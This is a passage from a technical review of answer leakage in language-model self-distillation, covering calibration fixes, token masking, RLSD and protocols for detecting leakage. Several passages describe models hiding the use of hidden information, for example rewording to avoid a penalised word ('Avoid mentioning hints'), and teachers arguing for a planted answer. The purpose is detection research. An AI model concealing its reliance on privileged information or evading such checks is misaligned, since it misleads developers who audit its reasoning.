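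After SDFT on the tool tasks, the model's stated confidence was close to certainty almost every time. The chance that a correct response had strictly higher confidence than an incorrect one fell from 40% to 8.5%, so the score was almost useless for spotting mistakes.

It is also unclear how much of the overconfidence comes from hidden information. Models trained with GRPO, which has no informed teacher, were about as badly calibrated as those trained with SDPO. On the tool tasks, their expected calibration errors were 0.304 and 0.298, respectively. This measure groups responses by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. In the SDFT prompt that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, the demonstration also ends with "Confidence: 1.0", which the teacher could copy instead of judging how confident to be.

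The remedy, calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), trains the student to state its own success rate as its confidence. The student attempts a question eight times without seeing the answer, and a program checks the results. If six attempts succeed, the target is 0.75. The student then writes a response, and the software replaces its stated confidence with 0.75. The software makes the same change to the example in the teacher's prompt, so that the teacher also predicts 0.75. Training then uses the usual reverse KL at every position.

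The target still depends on the gold answer, because the program uses it to check the attempts. But the target now reflects how often the student succeeds without seeing the answer. The program keeps measuring this success rate during training, so the target rises as the student improves.

The new number can't influence the student's reasoning, which comes before it in the response. It could in principle change how the teacher scores that reasoning, because it appears in the teacher's prompt before everything the teacher scores. Any such effect seems harmless, since accuracy barely changed in chemistry and rose by three to five points on the tool tasks.

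Applying the remedy to SDFT on the tool tasks brought mean confidence within a percentage point of accuracy and raised the chance of ranking a correct response above an incorrect one from 8.5% to 55.5%. But the calibration error fell only from 0.321 to 0.228, because overconfidence on some responses and underconfidence on others cancelled out in the average.

One limit is that every attempt at a question gets the same target. If the student succeeds on six of eight attempts, the two failed attempts also get a target of 0.75. The student can learn which questions are hard for it, but not whether or where a particular derivation went wrong.

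Calibration also transferred only in part when Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the tool tasks and tested it on chemistry. CaOPD had a lower calibration error than SDFT (0.358 against 0.599), but it was no better at ranking correct responses above incorrect ones (34.8% against 35.3%). The model had apparently learned to state lower confidence in general, rather than specifically on the responses that were more likely to be wrong.

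### When a verdict gives a calibrated target

A signal for each attempt would fix the first limit, and the gold answer could help provide it. Suppose the student must predict one more token, "right" or "wrong", after finishing a response. The teacher has the gold answer, so it gives the correct verdict a probability near 1.

With forward KL, the student's best prediction is the average of the teacher's verdicts over all the attempts it can't tell apart. If 70% of those attempts are correct, the student should give "right" a probability of about 0.70. Averaging over the hidden answer is a problem when the student needs to learn how to search, but here it produces the calibrated confidence we want.

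This holds only if the student wrote the attempt without the answer and the developers keep right and wrong attempts in their natural proportions. If they filter out the wrong attempts, as STaR does, every remaining verdict is "right" and the student learns to always be certain.

The teacher must also judge the student's attempt, not its own chance of success. Zhang and colleagues prove two results that seem to conflict without this distinction. When the teacher grades what the student wrote, the best estimate of the informed success probability, given only the question, is the student's own success rate. When the teacher instead reports how well it would do if shown the answer, helpful privileged information pushes that probability above the student's rate.

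Reverse KL would distort the target by exaggerating the student's evidence. In the A-or-B example, it raised 0.70 to 0.86. CaOPD uses reverse KL, but its target is a moderate number instead of a near-certain verdict.

Finally, the developer has to read the confidence from the token's probability. If the student instead writes its verdict as "1.0" or "0.0", training with forward KL makes it write "1.0" at random 70% of the time. Its average stated confidence is then correct, which satisfies the definition of calibration that Zhang and colleagues use. But when it writes "1.0", it is right only 70% of the time.

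A student that meets all these conditions could still memorise the training answers. Its verdicts would then be accurate on those questions but unreliable on new ones, so a developer would need to measure calibration on questions outside the training set.

### The start of failed attempts

A mask can also depend on whether the student succeeded. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* masks everything after the first 100 tokens of a failed attempt. The researchers chose the cutoff by tracking the teacher's average uncertainty from the start of each response. It was about the same for correct and failed attempts at first, but became higher on failed attempts after roughly 100 tokens.

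The method beat standard OPSD by an average of 2.1 points with a 1.7B-parameter student, 2.3 points with a 4B student and 2.7 points with an 8B student across the 2024 and 2025 AIME and the 2025 HMMT. Training on mathematics problems also lowered scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, less with this method than with standard OPSD. The 8B student's score fell from 53.5% to 52.5% with this method and to 45.5% with standard OPSD. The 4B student's score fell from 60.3% to 54.1% with this method and to 49.2% with standard OPSD.

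The researchers used the 100-token cutoff to avoid unreliable scores, and they didn't measure leakage. The cutoff does remove one bad signal, the push to state the gold answer after a calculation that led to a different one, because the answer in a long failed attempt comes well after the first 100 tokens.

But the student has the least information relative to the teacher at the start of a response, because it hasn't worked anything out yet. A teacher that assigns high probability to stating a result immediately, or to opening with a mention of a reference solution, can still teach those habits within 100 tokens, and on correct attempts it can teach them anywhere in the response.

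The method also uses forward KL on correct attempts and reverse KL on failed ones, which affects how fast a student picks up a new phrase. Let $r$ be the teacher's probability for a token divided by the student's. The upward push on the token is the student's probability times a coefficient, which is $r - 1$ for forward KL and $\log r$ for reverse KL. Suppose the teacher gives "reference" a probability of 0.05 and the student gives it 0.001, so $r$ is 50. The push is then about 0.049 with forward KL and 0.004 with reverse KL. Reverse KL should therefore be much slower to introduce a phrase that the student almost never uses. This would be easy to test, since the paper already includes versions of the method that use only one divergence, and references could be counted separately for each.

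### Tokens where the teacher becomes more certain

*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) selects tokens by how the privileged information changes the teacher's certainty. The student is a judge that reads a question and two responses, reasons about them and picks the better one. The teacher's prompt also includes a human annotator's explanation of the preference, a sentence or two long, which usually reveals the verdict.

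For each position, they calculate the entropy shift:

$$\Delta H = H(\text{student}) - H(\text{teacher})$$

A positive shift means that the explanation made the teacher more certain than the student. In one case, the annotator wrote that a response "correctly includes" something, and the teacher gave "Correctness" a probability of 0.97, while the student split its probability between several criteria. A negative shift means that the teacher was less certain than the student. When judging a story, the student gave "Originality" a probability of 0.83 as its next criterion, while the teacher spread its probability over alternatives such as correctness and fidelity.

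The entropy shift is closely related to the mutual information in the forward-KL loss. If the student already matches the marginal teacher, the shift averaged over possible explanations equals that mutual information. Dropping the positions with the largest shifts should therefore remove many of the tokens whose prediction depends most on information the student isn't given.

The mask won't remove every answer-informed correction, because it tends to keep those the student gets when it is confidently wrong. Suppose the student gives verdict A a probability of 0.99, the correct verdict is B, and the teacher gives B a probability of 0.9. The explanation has reversed the prediction, but the teacher is less certain than the student, so the shift is −0.39 bits and the mask would tend to keep the token. If the student had been undecided, the shift would have been positive and the mask would probably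 have dropped the token.

In each response, Hong and colleagues masked the 70% of positions with the highest shifts. The table gives average accuracy on two tests of judging ability for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Each masked version keeps 30% of the positions.

| Positions used for training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 80.2% |
| Lowest entropy shift | 82.5% |
| Highest entropy shift | 79.2% |
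| Largest change in either direction | 79.7% |
| Random | 79.6% |

A judge trained with reinforcement learning, without the explanations, scored 80.3%. The informed teacher helped most where the choice of criterion matters. On questions of factual accuracy, the masked student scored 79.2%, compared with 71.8% for the reinforcement-learning judge. On one of the two mathematics tests, where the criterion is obvious, the reinforcement-learning judge scored 87.4%, higher than the student's 84.2%.

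The random and reversed masks show that the gain doesn't come just from training on fewer tokens. Hong and colleagues think that high-shift positions make the student memorise one way of naming a criterion, while low-shift positions preserve several good options. Judges trained with the mask did use a wider range of criteria.

Another of their experiments fits this explanation less well. In their analysis, the 30% of positions with the highest shifts accounted for much of the loss, and the middle 40% for very little. If the high-shift positions do the harm, masking them alone should bring most of the benefit, but it raised accuracy by only 0.5 points. Most of the gain came from also masking the middle positions, which should have made little difference. Repeated training runs would show whether this pattern is real or noise.

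### A reward for the direction, a teacher for the size

With all these masks, the teacher still determines whether the student's probabilities rise or fall at the positions the masks keep. Yang and colleagues' method, RLSD (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards plus self-distillation), instead uses a program's check of the final answer to determine whether training makes the response more or less likely. The teacher, with the gold answer in its prompt, only adjusts how much each token counts.

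GRPO gives all tokens in a response the same advantage $A$, based on the response's reward relative to its group's average. RLSD gives each token a weight:

$$w_t = \left(\frac{P_T(y_t)}{P_S(y_t)}\right)^{\mathrm{sign}(A)}$$

$P_T$ and $P_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to the token the student wrote. In a successful response, tokens that the teacher favours get more credit. In a failed response, tokens that the teacher disfavours get more blame. The advantage for each token is then

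$$\hat A_t = A\,\big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\big]$$

where "clip" means that weights below 0.8 become 0.8 and weights above 1.2 become 1.2. The training run begins with $\lambda = 0.5$, so the teacher can change a token's advantage by at most 10%. $\lambda$ falls to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps, and the rest of the run is ordinary GRPO. (This is the version in their algorithm. They also print an objective without $\lambda$ that takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, which would leave the penalties in failed responses unbounded.)

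On the five tests of reasoning about images, RLSD averaged 56.2%, 2.3 points above GRPO and 3.7 above OPSD. Adding the OPSD loss to the GRPO loss gave 52.9%, about a point below GRPO alone. RLSD also used less privileged information than OPSD, since its teacher was given only the final answer and not a worked solution.

RLSD improves on GRPO by more than two points, which is surprising because its adjustment is at most 10% and applies only in the first quarter of training. Yang and colleagues illustrate the weights with a problem about counting cubes, where the decisive subtraction gets more credit than phrases like "Looking at the image". But they don't compare RLSD with random weights of the same size, or with a teacher that has the answer to a different question. The second comparison matters because in several OPSD experiments, a swapped solution did as well as the right one.

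### Whether RLSD rules out leakage

Yang and colleagues also offer a theorem that RLSD is free of leakage. They argue that the gold answer affects only the size of each token's update and never its sign, that a token the student would never write gets no update, and that clipping limits the token weights. They conclude that no pattern from the privileged information can enter the direction of the student's parameter updates.

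The premise about signs is correct for each token, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because an update adds up the gradients of many tokens and changing their relative sizes changes the direction of the sum. Suppose two tokens in a successful response have gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. GRPO moves the weights along $(1,1)$. If the teacher favours the first token and disfavours the second, RLSD moves them along $(1.1, 0.9)$. A different gold answer might reverse which token the teacher favours, and the direction would then be $(0.9, 1.1)$.

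The teacher can even determine whether a word becomes more or less likely overall. Suppose the student attempts a question eight times and succeeds in four, so the advantages are +1 and −1, and that all the responses have the same length. Two of the successful responses and two of the failed ones begin with the word "Answer". In GRPO, the four pushes on that word cancel out. Now suppose the teacher gives "Answer" at least 25% more probability than the student does. The weighted advantages are 1.1 in the successful responses and −0.9 in the failed ones, for a total of

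$$2 \times 1.1 - 2 \times 0.9 = +0.4$$

The student becomes more likely to begin with "Answer". If the teacher had disfavoured the word to a similar degree, the total would have been −0.4 with the same reward.

This follows from the formula. Write $\Delta_t$ for the logarithm of $P_T(y_t)/P_S(y_t)$. When $\Delta_t$ is small, $w_t$ is about $1 + \mathrm{sign}(A)\,\Delta_t$, so

$$\hat A_t \approx A + \lambda\,|A|\,\Delta_t$$

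The first term is GRPO. Yang and colleagues show that using $\Delta_t$ as the advantage is the same as minimising the reverse KL between student and teacher. RLSD is therefore approximately GRPO plus a small amount of reverse-KL self-distillation, the kind of training they say causes leakage.

The other two parts of the theorem are weaker than they sound. A language model gives every token some probability, so the student could write any token. A phrase such as "the reference solution says" is very rare at first, but once the student writes it, the weights can reinforce it. Clipping slows this but doesn't prevent it.

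In the OPSD variant that used only the student's most probable token, the teacher only scaled updates, by the same ratio $P_T/P_S$ as in RLSD, and the student still leaked. RLSD adds a reward and a tight limit on the ratio, and these probably matter more than whether the teacher sets the size or the direction of an update.

The weights might also encourage a student to state its answer early. Yang and colleagues interpret $P_T/P_S$ as the factor by which a token raises the probability of the gold answer. In a correct response, the token that first reveals the answer should therefore get a large weight, whether it comes after a derivation or at the start. In the 3 × 4 example, the ratio for "12" was 1.5, so a correct guess would get the maximum extra credit. Wrong guesses would get extra blame, which would discourage early answers on questions where the student often guesses wrong.

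In practice, leakage from RLSD is probably slight. The teacher's influence is small and ends after 50 steps, and GRPO then has 150 steps to discourage habits that lead to wrong answers. But GRPO wouldn't discourage a phrase that doesn't affect accuracy. Yang and colleagues counted overt references for OPSD and its two variants. The same count for RLSD, especially around step 50, would be better evidence than the theorem.

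## Checking teachers and trained models for leakage

A developer can check a teacher for leakage before training a student on its output, for example by putting a wrong answer in the teacher's prompt and seeing whether its reasoning changes to match.

### Swapping the answer in the teacher's prompt

The answer-swap probe in *One Student, Many Teachers*, described earlier, used science and biology questions with a fixed set of possible answers. The follow rate is the share of the teacher's solutions that end in the planted answer. In one example, the gold answer was C and the planted answer was A. The teacher argued for A and ruled out the other three options.

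A teacher unaffected by the planted answer would still sometimes choose it by mistake. If the teacher is right with probability $a$ and spreads its errors evenly over the other $k-1$ options, this happens with probability $(1-a)/(k-1)$, the chance rate in the table.

| Teacher | Science, follow rate | Science, chance | Biology, follow rate | Biology, chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the prompt | 59.1% | 13.3% | 62.5% | 14.0% |
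| Learned prompt | 15.9% | 15.8% | 12.5% | 14.0% |

The learned prompt is a set of several hundred vectors placed before the question. The researchers trained these vectors on worked examples without changing the network's weights, a technique called prompt tuning.

There were only 44 science questions and 40 biology questions. The science follow rate was 59.1% (26 of 44), with a 95% interval of about 44% to 72%, so even the low end is far above chance.

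The low follow rates of the prompt-tuned teacher are less informative. Its prompt has no place for an answer, so the researchers had nothing to swap, and the teacher could match the wrong answer only by accident. The gold answers may also have influenced this teacher earlier, because for biology and tool use, a larger Qwen model was given them when it wrote the reasoning in the worked examples. The probe can't detect this influence because it changes only the current prompt.

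A high follow rate shows that the teacher will argue for an answer because it is in the prompt, but a low rate doesn't show that the teacher is safe. A capable model may reject a wrong answer it can refute and still work backward from a right one. A model is least able to refute wrong answers to questions it can't solve, so developers should report the follow rate for those questions separately. The researchers left mathematics for later because it requires plausible wrong numbers.

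The probe also tests what the teacher writes, but in on-policy self-distillation the teacher only scores the student's response. A version for that setting would keep the response fixed, swap the answer in the teacher's prompt, and measure how much the teacher's probability for each token changes.

The students of the two teachers did very differently. The table gives average accuracy over science, tool use, biology and mathematics.

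| Student | Before training | Teacher with the gold answer | Prompt-tuned teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 21.2% | 22.6% | 53.9% |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 39.3% | 42.4% | 49.6% |

The prompt-tuned teacher had also learned from between 405 and 3,846 worked examples per task, which the other teacher never saw, so the follow rates may not be the only cause of this gap. On the science and tool tasks, the teacher with the gold answer had little to teach the Qwen student, because at least 85% of the teacher's ten most likely next tokens were already among the student's ten most likely. The student hardly improved, but that doesn't show it picked up bad habits. On mathematics, the Phi student did slightly better with the gold-answer teacher (62.0%) than with the prompt-tuned one (61.4%).

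### Counting references to hidden information

Once training is under way, the easiest check is a word search. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* uses one in its tests of π-Distill, a method in which a single network acts as both teacher and student, and the teacher writes the training text. The privileged information comes from a stronger model's successful run on the same task. It is the list of tools that model called, that list with each tool's inputs, or a hint that summarises the run.

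The researchers flagged any response that contained one of ten terms, including "hint", "secret" and "correct tool calls". The share of flagged responses in the training text rose during training with all three kinds of privileged information. It was highest when the teacher saw only the names of the tools, which reveal less than the names and inputs together. The number of overt references is therefore a poor guide to how much the teacher has been shown.

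They also tried subtracting 0.1 from the reward for each flagged word. This slightly lowered the share of flagged responses and left task performance almost unchanged. The references may have been a harmless by-product of having a hint, or the teacher may have relied on the hint just as much and mentioned it less, but the experiment doesn't show which.

The rising count came from text written by the teacher, which had the hidden information. When the researchers tested the eight-billion-parameter student without that information, flagged words did not become more common over 300 training steps. In Yang and colleagues' OPSD students, however, references to an unseen solution kept increasing. The π-Distill researchers kept the penalty in their main experiments, which may partly explain the difference. A developer should run the count on the student's own responses, without the hidden information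 in its prompt.

A word that the developer penalises in training also becomes less useful for checking the trained model. A model that loses reward for writing "hint" may learn to write "the suggested steps" instead. One transcript from a travel-planning run includes the reminder "Avoid mentioning hints, just present the plan logically." A search for "hint" would flag that reminder, but not a plan that followed the same advice without stating it. It is better to keep a second list of phrases that is never used in the reward, and to read a random sample of the responses that neither list flags.

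π-Distill reports that words such as "hint" had an unusually high KL divergence between teacher and student. The list could therefore be built from data by ranking tokens by that divergence and adding the ones that refer to a source.

### Finding where an answer first appears

A student can also state a result too early without mentioning any source. Lee and colleagues measured this with the answer-first rate, but any such measure requires reliably identifying the sentence that states the answer. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) built and validated two kinds of detector for this in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*.

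For competition mathematics, they used a rule-based program that searches for the gold answer inside a box, after "therefore", after a phrase like "the answer is", or standing alone as a number. For multiple-choice science and law-school admission questions, they used a judge model with 12 billion parameters. The judge reads one sentence with the text before it and assigns a probability to each option letter and to "no conclusion here".

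They checked both detectors against sentences they had labelled by hand. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that state an answer, and recall is the share of answer-stating sentences that the detector flags. F1 combines the two.

| Questions | Detector | Labelled sentences | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Rules | 100 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| GPQA science | Judge model | 37 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
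| LSAT logic | Judge model | 68 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The science figures are rough because only seven of the 37 sentences stated an answer. The judge found six of those seven and wrongly flagged three others. The rules are more precise, but they miss about a quarter of the statements, and a rule of this kind would probably miss an answer of 0.5 written as "one half".

The mathematics detector searches for the gold answer, which suits a teacher that has seen it. For a trained student, the detector should search for the student's own final answer, because a student that guesses early will often guess wrong, and a search for the gold answer would miss most of those guesses.

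Roytburg and colleagues also measured how often early answers occur in correct responses from twelve open reasoning models that saw only the question. The answer appeared before the halfway point in 15.6% of the mathematics responses, 12.6% of the science responses and 10.2% of the logic responses. An early answer in a single response is therefore weak evidence of leakage. The evidence is much better if a student answers early more often than a comparable student trained without the gold answer.

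### Replaying a prefix with the answer key removed

A position detector finds only answers that the text states, but the opening of a solution can determine the answer without stating it. To test for this with replay, the developer cuts a response off partway, has a model answer immediately from the partial text, and records whether the answer is right. *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a serious flaw in the obvious way to run this test, and a fix for it.

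A three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model acted as a tutor and wrote step-by-step explanations for 1,000 grade-school word problems from GSM8K under each of three prompts. The first prompt contained only the question. The second added a private answer key, a note with the gold answer and an instruction to write "as if deriving the answer from the problem". The third included the same note, but with the gold answer increased by one.

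They cut each explanation after 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its tokens. At each cut, they told the model to stop reasoning and give only a final answer. A prefix passed if that answer matched the gold answer.

When the answer key stays in the prompt, nearly every prefix of an explanation passes the test. This doesn't show that the explanations reveal the answer from the start, because the model can read the key and passes even with no explanation. Shen and colleagues therefore replayed the same prefixes with the key removed, a test they call context-masked replay.

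| Explanation written with | Key in the prompt during the test? | No explanation | First 10% | Whole explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | No | 11.6% | 11.3% | 78.4% |
| Question and gold answer | Yes | 99.8% | 99.7% | 91.9% |
| Question and gold answer | No | 11.6% | 12.6% | 89.6% |

Removing the key lowered the pass rate at the 10% cut from 99.7% to 12.6%, about the same rate as for explanations written without the key. At that cut, 871 explanations passed only while the key was visible, and none passed only after its removal.

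One problem asks how many 8-ounce bottles of sunscreen Pamela needs if she uses an ounce an hour and is outside for 4 hours a day over 8 days. She needs 32 ounces, so the answer is 4. With the key in the prompt, the model answers 4 at every cut. Without it, the same prefixes yield wrong answers or none until the explanation is complete. (This problem would also fool a detector that searches for the number 4 on its own, because an explanation that restates the question mentions "4 hours" in its first line.)

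To compare whole curves, they calculate the area under the pass rate between the 10% and 100% cuts. The area is 0.9 for an explanation that passes everywhere and 0.375 for one that first passes at the 75% cut and keeps passing. The median area was 0.900 with the key visible, 0.375 with it removed, and 0.375 for explanations written from the question alone. On the 746 problems where both explanations ended correctly, the average difference in area after removing the key was −0.009, with a 95% interval from −0.020 to 0.003.

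So seeing the answer did not make these explanations reveal it any sooner. This differs from Lee and colleagues' result, probably in part because their prompt asked for reasoning that reaches a given answer. The word problems were also easy for the tutor, which solved 78% of them without help. Because the test used one small model and one set of easy problems, the result is better evidence for the testing procedure than for any general claim about answer-conditioned text.

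Giving the teacher a false answer key showed that it depended on the key. Its accuracy was 78.2% with no key and 61.3% with the false one, and 272 of its 1,000 responses ended in the false answer. The answer-swap probe would have caught this dependence, but a developer who ran only the masked replay would have missed it.

Requiring an immediate answer is essential to replay, as Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Reasoning that Travels*. They gave weaker models the opening parts of stronger models' solutions. In one condition the weaker model had to answer immediately, and in the other it could continue reasoning. On AIME problems, 94.5% of the first correct immediate answers came at or after the point where the solution had stated the answer. When the weaker models could continue reasoning, 88% of their first correct answers came before that point. Letting a model continue therefore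 measures how useful an opening is to a model that can reason from it. If replay allowed this, a good plan would look like a leaked answer.

### Replaying a trained student's responses

Shen and colleagues tested a tutor whose prompt contained the key. A trained student has no key in its prompt to remove, but it may have memorised the answers to its training questions. If it reads its own prefixes, it can pass from memory at every cut, just as the tutor passed by reading the key. The original model from before training is a better reader because it has not learned these answers from the teacher.

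If a student's opening already determines the right answer to a new question, this early pass shows skill or luck, because the student has no hidden information about the question. Early commitment would suggest leakage. It occurs when the answer forced from a short prefix already matches the student's own final answer, right or wrong. For example, a student might answer a new question with "The answer is 13, because" and then defend 13, when the correct answer is 12. The answer forced from that prefix doesn't match the gold answer but does match the student's final answer, so a developer should record both comparisons.

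The original model may not pick up on a cue that the student has learned to use. In the earlier judge example, the teacher's plans usually checked the worse response first, and the student learned to rely on that order. A developer can test for such a cue by editing the student's plan so that it checks the other response first, then letting the student finish. If the verdict often changes with the order, the student is using its own plan as evidence. This test works only for cues that a developer thinks to edit.

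### Early correct answers on easy questions

Replay raises many false alarms because models can answer some questions immediately. In the tutor experiment, 11.6% of the word problems passed with no explanation. At that rate, if 10 out of 1,000 prefixes leaked the answer, the test would flag those 10 and around 115 others, so only about 8% of the flags would be genuine.

General knowledge makes this worse. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, Cheng and colleagues found that 64.4% of first correct immediate answers came before the solution stated the answer. The weaker models often had prior knowledge of the subject or could pick a likely option. With only two possible verdicts, as in the judge example, guessing alone passes half the time.

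Successful training makes a student better at arithmetic, so more questions become easy for it and it answers them sooner. A developer who compares the student only with the untrained model could mistake this improvement for leakage.

The empty prefix gives a baseline for each question. Comparing students on questions of similar difficulty also helps. Difficulty can be measured, for instance, by how many of eight attempts the original model gets right without the gold answer. Early commitment is most suspicious on questions that the original model rarely solves, especially when the student's early answers to them are usually wrong.

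### A combined protocol

All of these measurements need a control student whose teacher is not shown the gold answer. The control and the student being tested should have the same starting model, questions, number of training steps, response length limit and filtering. Each student should be trained with at least three random seeds. For OPSD, a third student whose teacher sees an unrelated solution helps separate the effect of the right answer from the effect of seeing any solution.

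Without a control, it is easy to credit the teacher's information with gains that would have come anyway. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, measured this in a related setting, where a model gets up to ten attempts at an olympiad problem. Accuracy rose by 20.7 points when models simply tried again, and by 36.9 points when each had feedback from the teacher that helped it most. More than half of the improvement therefore needed no teacher. (They withheld the solution from teachers in their main experiments because smaller models tend to give it away.)

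The developer then tests every student on a sample of training questions and on fresh ones, showing it only the question. Some fresh questions can be training problems with the numbers changed so that the answer is different, and a student can't solve these by recalling the old answer. Others should be newer than the model's training data, to reduce contamination.

| Measurement | Result that suggests leakage | Another possible cause |
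|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training and fresh questions | The informed student leads the control only on training questions | The fresh questions differ in difficulty or style |
| References to a hidden source | More than in the control's responses | Ordinary uses of words like "hint" |
| Position of the student's own final answer | Earlier than the control's at equal difficulty | A change in response length |
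| Replay at 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, read by the original model | Short prefixes match the student's final answer more often than the control's do | The student has become better at the task |
| Stated confidence minus accuracy | A wider gap than the control's | Training examples that always state full confidence |

In a hypothetical example, the informed student scores 82% on training questions and 61% on fresh ones, while the control scores 74% and 66%. The informed student is eight points ahead on training questions but five behind on fresh ones, which suggests that it memorised answers. If it also commits to an answer early on hard fresh questions and is usually wrong when it does, it has probably learned to guess first. If both students commit equally early, the five-point deficit on fresh questions needs another explanation, such as the informed student checking its work less.

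The accuracy tests should allow long responses, because short limits hid the damage to Kaur and colleagues' students.

### How many outputs to check

Finding no leaks in a sample doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If each output leaks independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in 300 is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

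$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

If none of 300 outputs leaks the answer, the true leakage rate could still be about 1%. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of outputs, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean outputs.

Leakage can occur in fewer than 1% of responses. In the AR-OPD experiments, the student trained by the full-solution teacher showed signs of leakage in 23 of 5,000 responses. At that rate, a sample of 300 responses would contain no signs of leakage about one time in four.

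The calculation assumes a perfect detector. If the detector catches only 74% of leaks, as the rules did with stated answers, the limit after 300 clean outputs rises from 1.0% to 1.3%. Repeated attempts at the same question also provide less evidence than attempts at separate questions. If the 300 outputs are ten attempts at each of 30 questions, and a student either always leaks on a question or never does, the effective sample size is 30 and the limit is 9.5%.

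Comparing two students can take even more outputs. A developer needs about 260 responses from each student to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between early-answer rates of 49% and 37%. A three-point difference requires about 4,200 from each, although testing both students on the same questions can reduce that number.

A larger sample doesn't help detect a habit that none of the measurements covers. For example, a student that has learned to check its work less often may cite no source, state its answer at the usual point and commit to it no earlier than the control does. Its confidence may also match its accuracy, if both have fallen. Only comparing its accuracy with the control's could then reveal a problem, and only if the test questions are hard enough that skipping checks lowers accuracy.
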